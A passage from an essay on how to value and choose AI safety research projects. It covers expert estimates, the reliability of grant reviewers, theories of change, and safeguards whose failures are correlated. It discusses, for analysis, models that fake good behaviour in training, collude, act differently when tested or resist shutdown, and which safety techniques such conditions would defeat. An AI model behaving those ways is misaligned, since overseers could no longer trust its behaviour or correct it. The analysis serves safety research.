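Sempere then chose one work as the unit and calculated the value of each other work by multiplying the ratios along each chain of comparisons linking it to the unit. Suppose someone values an essay at 4 times a blog post, and the blog post at 10 times the unit, so the essay is worth 40 by this chain. If another chain gives 20 and a direct comparison gives 10, the combined value is the geometric mean, the cube root of 40 × 20 × 10, which is 20.

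The chains often disagreed with direct comparisons by much more than this. One researcher's ratios along a chain were 2, 100 and 2, which makes the work at the top 400 times as valuable as the work at the bottom, but he gave a ratio of 33 when he compared the two directly. Another researcher tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but even he gave a direct ratio of 10 for one pair when the ratios along the chain multiplied to 50,000.

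The researchers also disagreed about how much research varies in value. On average, they thought the best of the 15 works was 7.6 orders of magnitude more valuable than the worst, or about 40 million times. Individual estimates ranged from 5.1 to 12.6 orders of magnitude. A commenter defended such large ratios by comparing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a short wiki entry. If the book has 100,000 times as many readers, a topic 1,000 times as important, and 1,000 times as many new ideas, the ratio is 100 billion.

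The researchers agreed much more about the order of the works than about how many times more valuable one was than another. The order is enough for a funder choosing between projects that cost the same. But if one project costs twenty times as much as another, the funder needs to know whether it's 33 or 400 times as valuable, or perhaps only 10.

These results probably make the researchers look worse than they are. They spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure whether "value" meant a work's total value or only the value it added beyond what would have happened anyway. Sempere had planned to use the combined answers as a standard for judging new research, but they were so inconsistent that he decided to improve the method first.

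### Two methods, two answers

In September 2022, Sempere asked six people with some knowledge of AI safety to estimate the value of the grants of over $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in the field in 2018. They knew roughly what had happened since, so their task should have been easier than judging a new proposal.

Five of the six valued the grants in two ways. One was pairwise comparison, this time with ranges instead of single ratios. The other used a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant from a group of similar grants, and then compared the reference grants with a larger reference point, a year of Paul Christiano's work.

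The ranges each person gave by the two methods often did not overlap. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that a grant's value was between 10 and 100 by one method, and between 500 and 1,000 by the other. At least one of these ranges must be wrong, so people should have been much less sure than their ranges implied. Sempere also thought the ranges were generally too narrow, although he may not have made clear whether he wanted the grants' actual or expected values.

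About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates. This time, their ranges mostly overlapped. All six ranges for GovAI's grant overlapped, on a scale where all the grants together were worth roughly 100. The narrowest ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. This is weak agreement, since the widest range overlaps with almost anything, and another person's range went below zero, meaning they thought the grant might have done harm.

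### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

People may agree after a discussion because they have learned the same facts or all defer to the person who knows most, which are good reasons to trust the group more. They may also agree because one person spoke confidently or nobody wanted to argue. Sempere considers all of these possible and counts the agreement as weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

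Suppose five judges each have a 60 per cent chance of correctly saying which of two grants did more good. If they judge independently and then vote, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If they talk first and all adopt the view of the most confident judge, who is no more accurate than the others, they will all agree but be right only 60 per cent of the time.

Shared information can have the same effect. Sempere gave everyone a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions. If he was too generous about a grant, all six could overrate it, and talking to each other would not correct the mistake.

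Studies of larger funders give more reason for caution. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites research showing that panel discussions reduce disagreement between reviewers without making the final scores more reliable. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, researchers who studied panels like those at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, found that discussion increases disagreement between panels. Discussion can therefore make a panel's members agree more while making the funding decision depend more on which panel reviews the application.

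Sempere suggests having a separate group value the same grants without seeing the earlier answers. This would show how much of the agreement came from the first group's discussion. But both groups could still make the same mistake if they had learned about AI safety from the same few people.

### How far grant reviewers agree

For decades, governments have used experts to choose research projects, so there is much more evidence about grant reviewers than about AI safety experts. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

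Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were internally consistent, but different reviewers gave quite different scores to applications in which they found the same number of weaknesses.

Pier and colleagues gave their reviewers a hard test, because the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some immediately and others after revision. Reviewers agree more often about which applications to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81 to 82 per cent of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this difference comes from where the study set the cutoff for funding, because two reviewers can give a poor application very different scores and still both reject it.

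The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The average was between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder, which is below the 0.75 that people commonly call good.

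A single reviewer is much less reliable. Earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite found values for one reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, including 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, a funder needs between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. Nobody knows r for AI safety experts. If it were 0.26, an average of three ratings in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would have a reliability of 0.51, so about half of the variation between averages would not reflect differences between the research areas. Monitoring AI agents received nine ratings, and their average would have a reliability of 0.76.

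In Norway, some reviewers' habit of always being harsh or always being generous explained only about 3 per cent of the disagreement, so removing those reviewers would not have solved the problem. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application or had no explanation in the data. Reviewers the funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, so choosing better experts may not help much either. Individual reviewers' own inconsistency also adds noise. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who scored the same material again after two weeks were only moderately consistent.

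Reviewers for some funders agree much more closely. Those for the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union programme that pays for researchers' training, agreed very well even before they met. Some disagreement is also useful, because a reviewer who knows the mathematics and one who knows how AI companies work may each spot a problem that the other misses.

### Do better scores lead to better results?

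Even unreliable reviewers could pick better projects on average, and NIH reviewers seem to do so. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. The difference remained after the analysis controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding well-known applicants.

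Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. The NIH usually funds only the best 10 to 20 per cent of applications, so the reanalysis covered only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 per cent. Among these, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in results. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half only 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

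Both analyses can be right, because an effect can be real and still too small to guide individual choices. The average NIH grant in the data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 per cent drop is about 44 citations, which shows up clearly across 130,000 grants but hardly helps a funder choose between two of them.

Reviewers could identify the best applications, since those they scored in the top 2 per cent earned significantly more citations. Between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions are made, the scores barely predicted later citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth and then choose among them by lottery.

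Citations are a poor measure of value, so reviewers may be better judges than the correlation between their scores and citations suggests. That correlation is about 0.09 in Fang and colleagues' data. Suppose the correlation between citations and a project's true value is 0.5, and the errors in scores and citations are unrelated. The correlation between scores and true value would then be 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which is twice as high but still weak.

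Even weak judgement is useful when projects differ enormously in value. Suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and a funder picks the highest-rated of ten. That project will typically be about 1.4 times as valuable as the median project if the correlation between ratings and the logarithm of true value is 0.1, and about 6 times as valuable if the correlation is 0.5. A quick rating is therefore probably worth the hour it takes, though the highest-rated project probably won't be close to the best of the ten.

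### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

AI safety researchers often choose between ideas at a much earlier stage than NIH reviewers, who judge detailed proposals from people who will do the work themselves. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts judge ideas for research on language models by having other researchers carry out ideas that experts had already scored.

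Si and colleagues gave each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, picked at random from the topics that researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. The researchers did not know whether a person or the agent had written their idea, and they could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

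The scores below run from 1 to 10. "Effectiveness" is how well the reviewers expected the idea to work or, once the experiments were finished, how well it had worked.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
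| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher on every measure before anyone tried them and lower on every measure afterwards, although with so few projects the final gap could be due to chance. A funder who had backed the AI's ideas because of their higher initial scores would have gained no advantage and might have ended up with worse projects.

Random errors can't easily explain this, because they would have affected both groups in the same way. The first reviewers seem to have systematically overrated the AI's ideas, perhaps because they were guessing about results that the later reviewers could see. Newer models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers could still overrate some kinds of proposal, such as ambitious plans with no experiments behind them.

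Within each group, an idea's scores before and after the work were also only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI's ideas, excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, so the ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later ones less. Part of the weakness comes from noise in the reviews. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that reviewers in the earlier study agreed with each other about the ideas only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

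Such tests are rare partly because they are expensive. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid, the 43 projects and their reviews cost roughly $120,000 before computing costs. Only six of the projects were about safety, and all 43 were judged by reviewers' opinions of short papers rather than by any measure of the research's usefulness.

### Language models that predict results

Even if experts struggle to predict which idea will work, an AI system might learn to do so from thousands of past results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models, given a goal and two competing ideas, could predict which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers.

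That result is over a year old and comes from models with no special training for the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models on pairs of ideas and their scores from public benchmark leaderboards to predict which idea in each pair scored higher. If this works well enough, it will take much less effort than asking people. The 2025 project recruited 25 experts to get human predictions for 45 pairs of ideas, and each prediction took five of them a combined total of over 45 minutes.

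A trained model could help the researcher with the detector decide which version to build first. Many papers report how well different detectors find hidden goals planted in a model, and she could use these results as training data. But a model trained on them would learn which detectors score well on benchmarks. It couldn't learn which ones prevent a catastrophe, because there are no past examples of that to train on.

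### Judging results that nobody can measure

An AI safety expert who overrates elegant theory may never find out, whereas an NIH reviewer with the same bias can notice it by looking up what became of the applications she praised. The funder also can't tell which safety experts to trust, because it can't compare their past ratings with how much each project lowered risk.

We have little reason to expect experts to be better at judging effects on existential risk than at predicting citations or benchmark scores. Both require guessing whether the research will work, but judging effects on risk also requires guessing what companies and governments will do with it. Experts may still be good at spotting proposals with serious flaws, as grant reviewers are. An expert's reasons for rejecting a project therefore deserve more weight than small differences between the scores of the remaining projects.

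A funder can get more out of experts by asking each one about the step they know best. An interpretability researcher can judge whether a proposed detector is likely to work, and an engineer at an AI company can judge whether her colleagues would run it. Neither has to say how "promising" the project is overall. People can later check both predictions and learn over time who predicts well. The last step, whether running the detector would prevent a disaster, remains a guess that nobody can check.

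The funder can also test experts' consistency without knowing any project's results. She could ask them to rate a few projects again a month later, or to compare the same two projects both directly and through a chain of intermediate comparisons, as Sempere did. If an expert's answers to the same question differ by a factor of ten, the funder shouldn't use them to choose between projects whose ratings differ by a factor of two. Consistent answers are not necessarily right, since an expert who always puts interpretability first would pass the test whether or not that ranking is correct.

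## What it means for a project to fit a larger plan

Nobody can check whether running the detector would prevent a disaster, so some people want to know at least which plan it belongs to. When they ask a researcher how her project fits into a plan for making AI safe, they may be demanding any of four things:

1. The project addresses an important problem.
2. The researcher has a story, leading from the project to safer AI, that persuades her.
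3. The story persuades other people.
4. The project is a necessary part of one specified solution.

The two other projects that the researcher with the detector had in mind show how different these demands are: the theorem about when an idealised agent would let its operators change its goals, and the evaluation for deployed models that notice when somebody is testing them.

| Demand | Theorem | Evaluation |
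|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Yes | Yes |
| Story that persuades the researcher | Usually, since the work may take years | Often, though curiosity is enough for a quick test |
| Story that persuades others | Mainly those who expect future AI to resemble the idealised agent | Most people who work with current models |
| Necessary part of one solution | Only in a plan that relies on such agents | Almost never |

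Both projects easily meet the requirement of addressing an important problem. An AI system that resists correction could do lasting damage, and a model that behaves well only when it is being tested makes every other safety test less trustworthy. But hundreds of weaker projects address the same two problems.

Requiring a story that persuades the researcher is stricter, but it still leaves her a lot of freedom. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a talk to students, Shlegeris gave the argument that persuaded him to work in the field, and said he didn't mean it as the one that should persuade them. He recommends writing down every step that has to hold, with a question mark wherever the answer is missing. A step may even rest on the fact that other people who seem smart believe it, as long as the researcher writes that down too.

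Shlegeris's own story about how his research could help had five steps, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held. Human-level AI would change the world enormously (95 per cent). It would come fairly soon and before anything else as important (60 per cent). People could do useful work in advance (70 per cent), developers would use a good solution (70 per cent), and his own research was the useful kind (50 per cent). The product is 14 per cent, somewhat lower than his enthusiasm for the work would suggest. In choosing technical projects, he mostly trusted Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shlegeris then worked.

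The same talk contains a story for the theorem. If somebody gave Shlegeris an infinitely fast computer, he still wouldn't know how to use it to find a drug for a particular disease. Making a real machine learning system safe is harder than using this imaginary computer safely, so people who can't solve the easier problem, which he calls a "relaxation", won't solve the real one. He also argues that a safety method should never rely on particular facts about how machine learning works, because those facts may change as systems improve. Somebody who thinks such facts are the best guide researchers have will find this story much less convincing.

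How much this matters depends on who has to act. The evaluation's story has to persuade the staff of the company that would run it, while a mathematician who works on the theorem for years only has to persuade a funder.

The evaluation fails the last requirement, even though the account of how it would help is easier to believe than the theorem's, because another test could do the same job, or a company could assume that every model behaves worse when nobody is watching. The theorem may be essential to a plan for building agents that provably accept correction and irrelevant to every other plan.

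To answer Shlegeris's best-case question, a researcher needs only a story that they find persuasive. A newcomer who takes the question to mean that a project must be a necessary part of the larger plan might drop the evaluation for no good reason.

### Blueprints and components

Whether a project can be a necessary part depends on the kind of agenda it belongs to. Some agendas start from a blueprint of the whole solution's structure, and researchers then look for the parts. MIRI's work on agent foundations is one example. Another is *The Plan*, John Wentworth's proposal to resolve confusions about agency before building an AI that learns human values.

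In other agendas, researchers start from existing methods and look for new components that work with them. The large AI companies mostly work this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has proposed an array of safety techniques and that OpenAI lists "defence in depth" among its core principles. Defence in depth means using several protections at once, so that people stay safe even if some fail.

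Both theoretical and experimental work can develop a component or follow a blueprint. A mathematician who proves how often a monitor can miss sabotage is developing a component, while an engineer who builds a small agent to the theorem's specification, to test whether it accepts correction, is working from a blueprint. A researcher can also work backward from a goal without a blueprint. Perez worked backward when he chose adversarial robustness, but he was looking for something to add to existing models.

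A project can fit a larger plan by filling a gap in a blueprint or by producing a component that people can combine with others. Some combinations are much easier than others. Dung and Mai note that developers can easily add human feedback, AI feedback and interpretability-based methods to models that have already learned most of their abilities. Other proposals assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, which is not how companies train models today.

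A component researcher can often find out within weeks whether her piece works with the others, while a blueprint researcher may have to wait years for the neighbouring parts to be built. But if safety needs something that no available method provides, people who only add components may not notice until late.

### Necessary parts and independent safeguards

Suppose a plan needs five parts to work, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of working. The plan then has a 3.1 per cent chance of success. If one team makes its part certain to work, the plan's chance doubles to 6.3 per cent. If the other four parts were already certain to work, the same achievement would raise the plan's chance from 50 to 100 per cent.

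Now suppose that the five projects are independent safeguards, and each stops half of the failures that reach it. The first safeguard cuts the share of failures that get through from 100 per cent to 50, while the fifth cuts it from 6.3 per cent to 3.1.

| Other projects already finished | Gain from completing a necessary part | Gain from adding a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points | 50 points |
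| 1 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 |

More generally, if the researcher's part has a chance p of working, making it certain adds

(1 − p) × the product of the other parts' chances

A safeguard that stops a share s of failures prevents

s × the product of the shares that the other safeguards let through

A project that supplies a necessary part of a plan becomes more valuable as people complete the other parts, whereas a safeguard becomes less valuable as people add other safeguards. A researcher who wants to build a safeguard where none exists therefore has little reason to worry about fitting a plan, but one who wants to supply a necessary part should check carefully whether anyone is producing the others.

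A funder who judges each grant separately can make a serious mistake when a plan needs every part to succeed. Making the first part certain adds only 3.1 percentage points, so the funder may reject it, and then reject the next one for the same reason. Making all five certain would have added 96.9 points. It makes more sense to judge the five grants together, provided somebody will actually do all five.

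A part of a plan can also be necessary without being worth working on now. Shlegeris's example is food for a spaceship to Mars. The crew would starve without it, but nobody needs to start a research programme today to make sure the crew packs it. In the earlier formula, the counterfactual share of such work is close to zero.

Economists have also studied production in which every part is necessary. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after a type of seal in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made this one kind malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product keeps its full value only if workers succeed at every task, and a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

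Kremer concludes that good workers end up together, because a firm whose other workers rarely make mistakes gains the most from hiring another good one. The same reasoning applies to research teams. Suppose two plans each have two necessary parts. Two strong teams each have a 90 per cent chance of completing a part, and two weaker teams each have a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one plan works is 86 per cent if the strong teams share a plan, and 70 per cent if each works with a weaker team.

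### Weakest links and best shots

A strong team that joins a plan should usually take the part most likely to fail. Suppose a plan needs five independent parts to succeed, four with a 90 per cent chance each and one with a 20 per cent chance. The plan then has a 13 per cent chance. Raising the weakest part's chance by ten points adds 6.6 points to the plan's chance, compared with 1.5 points for the same improvement to one of the other parts.

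In some cases, improving anything except the weakest part achieves nothing. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, applied this idea to public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that people's contributions add up. Hirshleifer also considered a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which everyone gets the level of the largest.

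If thieves could do equal damage with any company's most capable model, safety would depend on the company with the worst security, and improving security at the most careful company wouldn't help. By contrast, if one group discovers how to train reliably honest models and publishes the method, everyone can copy it, and the second-best method adds nothing. A best-shot project like this doesn't need to fit with anyone else's work, but it needs a real chance of producing the best method.

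The rules also affect whether people do their share. Hirshleifer shows that, compared with when contributions add up, people underprovide a public good much less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer found strong support for these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Hirshleifer thinks the weakest-link result helps explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

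A shared plan might make it easier to find people for dull but necessary work, because each team can see that the plan fails without its part. But a team has little reason to finish its part if it thinks another part will never be finished.

### Safeguards that fail together

The fifth safeguard may be worth even less than 3.1 points, because it may fail in the same situations as the other four. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent, and nine of the ten are useless.

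Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Some hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The versions were very reliable, and 23 of them gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of a million tests. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once.

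The students had worked separately, yet they gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest. People who find the same things hard tend to make the same mistakes. Supporters of the method replied that programs can fail independently if developers follow better practices.

AI systems have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent programs. It still helped, so using different models is better than using one. The study had not yet been peer reviewed.

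Nobody has comparable data on safety techniques, but Dung and Mai reasoned through which conditions could defeat seven of them. Human feedback and debate are already familiar. The other five are:

- **AI feedback**: a model judges another model's answers by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training**: developers train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
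- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
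| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
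| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques that developers can use most cheaply today, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two.

The individual entries are less reliable than the general point. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

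A less reliable safeguard can be more valuable if it fails in different situations from the existing one. Suppose that an existing safeguard fails in ten out of a hundred dangerous situations. One new safeguard would fail in only five, but all five are among those ten. Another would fail in thirty, independently of the existing safeguard. Adding the more reliable one would leave five situations in which both safeguards fail, while adding the less reliable one would leave only three.

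Sometimes the best project is to repair a weakness that several safeguards share. Suppose that five safeguards each stop half of all failures, but all five are useless in the same 10 per cent of situations. Together they let through 11.6 per cent of failures, compared with 3.1 per cent if they failed independently. Adding a sixth safeguard of the same kind would lower the 11.6 per cent by 0.9 percentage points. Repairing the shared weakness, so that the five work as well in those situations as elsewhere, would lower it by 9.8 points.

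### Parts that several plans can use

If six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations, a project that explains when this happens could help all six. Its value doesn't depend on any one plan succeeding, though it may not be the missing part of any particular plan.

Suppose three plans all need the same part, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of having everything else ready. The chance that the part would complete at least one plan is about 27 per cent. A fourth plan needs a part that no other plan can use, and has a 20 per cent chance of having everything else ready. If any one plan would be enough to make AI safe, the shared part is the better project, even though each of the three plans is less promising than the fourth. But if the three plans would be ready or unready together, the shared part would complete a plan only 10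 per cent of the time, and the specialised part would be the better project.

*AI risk intro 2* describes the case for work that seems good in many possible scenarios, and for "deconfusion", which means getting clearer about basic concepts such as intelligence and values before trying to use them. The theorem might be valuable in this second way even if nobody builds the idealised agent, because it could show engineers working on several plans what "accepting correction" should mean.

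Researchers can too easily claim that a project fits many plans. A vague project seems compatible with every plan, often because no plan would use it. To test the claim, a researcher could name two plans and say what people working on each would do differently if her project succeeded.

A method may also be worth having in reserve. Dung and Mai point out that it isn't yet clear whether current training methods will produce AI systems that resist being shut down. If they do, developers would benefit from another way to train them, such as a design for agents that don't resist shutdown. The work would go unused if the problem never arose, but it could still be worth doing, just as a fire extinguisher is worth buying even though most people never use one.

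### Plans that people abandon midway

Making the last of a plan's five necessary parts certain adds 50 percentage points to the plan's chance of success if the other four are certain. It adds less if the teams working on those four might leave for other projects. Suppose each of the four parts would work if its team finished it, but each team has a 20 per cent chance of leaving. The chance that all four finish is then 41 per cent, so making the last part certain adds only about 20 points.

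The researcher might then prefer a project that would be useful even if the plan collapsed. Suppose she could instead build a monitor that adds 30 points if the other teams finish and 15 if they don't. On average it adds 21 points, slightly more than the necessary part, even though it adds much less than that part if the other teams finish.

Working on the parts in sequence can reduce wasted work. If each of the five parts takes a year of work and has a 50 per cent chance of success, starting all five at once takes five years of work. Doing them one after another, and stopping at the first failure, takes 1.9 years of work on average. The plan has the same 3.1 per cent chance of success either way, but succeeding in sequence takes five calendar years instead of one, which may be too long.

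Kremer also considers production in stages, where a late mistake wastes more than an early one. He shows that the most reliable workers should do the last stages. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands himself. For a research plan, this suggests trying the riskiest parts first, as Steinhardt recommends, and saving the most dependable people for steps where a mistake could ruin years of finished work.

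Some parts of a plan remain more useful than others after the plan is abandoned. A company that gives up on the rest of a safety plan can still use a working monitor immediately. A half-finished mathematical theory may be useless until another group takes it up, and MIRI's turn towards policy has left fewer people to do so. But a correct theorem stays correct, so a new group could resume the work ten years later, when an evaluation written for today's models would probably be obsolete.

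## Should every project need a route to the final goal?

A mathematician who spends three years on the theorem about accepting correction is betting that somebody will eventually use it. Some people in AI safety think she shouldn't make this bet unless she can give an end-to-end story, which is a theory of change with no gaps between the current project and the final goal of safe AI.

Shlegeris's best-case question set off an argument about this in 2020. The case for requiring an end-to-end story has four premises:

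1. Some directions within AI safety are far more valuable than others.
2. Researchers who follow attractive problems drift away from useful ones.
3. Only reasoning back from the goal reveals which directions are valuable.
4. The field has no tested rules of thumb that could replace such reasoning.

Shlegeris put forward the first and third. One of his critics conceded the second, that the field could go wrong by getting absorbed in interesting but useless problems. Another offered the fourth as one of the strongest defences of Shlegeris's view. If all four are true, a researcher without a route has no good way to tell whether her work is worth doing.

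The requirement is less strict than it sounds, because only the researcher has to find the story convincing. Shlegeris often plays with ideas that excite him and studies subjects on a hunch that they might help. He also treats choosing a problem separately from choosing a method, because he thinks people can pick unusually important problems much more easily than unusually effective ways of solving them. So the mathematician could have a good account of why people need to understand correction and still not know whether her style of proof will lead to progress.

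To test how far they disagreed with Shlegeris, one critic imagined three people who study how to make machine learning systems transparent. The first saw the topic on a list and can't say how it helps. The second has deliberately put off that question, because she understands the risks from AI and can think of many situations in which transparency would be useful. The third has a complete story of how her work helps. The critic expected Shlegeris to agree that the first person's work looks unpromising. But the critic was often optimistic about the careers of people like the second and, if the third was very junior, might even advise her to put her story aside for a while and work through a logic textbook.

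### How much does the direction matter?

Some problems may matter much more than others, but a researcher may also be much better at some than at others. Suppose she gets five times as much done in interpretability as in theory. If the theoretical problem is a hundred times as important, she should work on theory, where she would still achieve twenty times as much. If it is only twice as important, she should work on interpretability.

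Shlegeris describes these two cases himself. His impression is that differences between whole causes, such as AI safety and global poverty, far outweigh differences in skill, but that within a cause, people should mostly go by what they are good at. This seems to weaken the first premise considerably. He also believes that some directions within AI safety are much more promising than others, so perhaps he would use backward reasoning to rule out the poor directions and skill to choose among the rest. That is close to how he used the best-case question, and it doesn't require a detailed route.

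As evidence for wanting more, he says that the people who do the best work on AI safety, such as Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, generally have a clear picture of how it leads to the goal. But he probably admires work more when someone can explain to him why it matters, so people who explain their work clearly would look better to him even if their results were no more useful. Very able researchers may also be good at both research and explaining it.

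### Looking where the light is

Wentworth gives the most forceful defence of the second premise in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He offers two explanations for how researchers end up doing this.

One is selection. Imagine two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to find a way to make an AI system report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can measure whether his work has made anyone safer.

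To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and have a 5 per cent chance each of making visible progress, while another 50 choose an easy problem and have an 80 per cent chance. If everyone without progress leaves, an average of 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, which now has 94 per cent of the researchers. The easy problem would have the same share however useful it was, so its popularity is no evidence of its value. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones.

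His other explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, realises that a capable AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For a few seconds she wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, finds nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she tells herself that the easier work is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest.

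Wentworth thinks arguing with Carol is nearly useless, because she will replace each rationalisation with another. If he is right, requiring a story won't help much either. Carol could write her rationalisation down as a theory of change, and it would pass Shlegeris's test because it persuades her. Wentworth would instead recruit different people. He thinks people need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems, and he would like such people to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

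One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible attention to tractability. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In many fields, most work is poor but a few people do good work, so Wentworth may be holding AI safety to an unusually high standard.

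The keys can illustrate the tractability reply. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they are under the light, where the man would have a 90 per cent chance of finding them, and a 90 per cent chance that they are in the dark park, where he would have a 1 per cent chance. He should search under the light, which gives him a 9 per cent chance of success instead of 0.9 per cent. The man in the joke is foolish only because he knows he lost them in the park. Wentworth assumes that most researchers are in that position, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Whether researchers have drifted away from useful problems therefore depends on whether anyone can tell where those problems are.

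### Finding the hard part

Soares tried to do this in 2022 by asking whether various proposals addressed what he considers a central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI system will quickly become capable in many new areas, much as humans did when they began to build up knowledge through culture instead of genes. He doubts that the good behaviour it learned in training would carry over equally well. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

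| Proposal | What it is meant to achieve | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|---|
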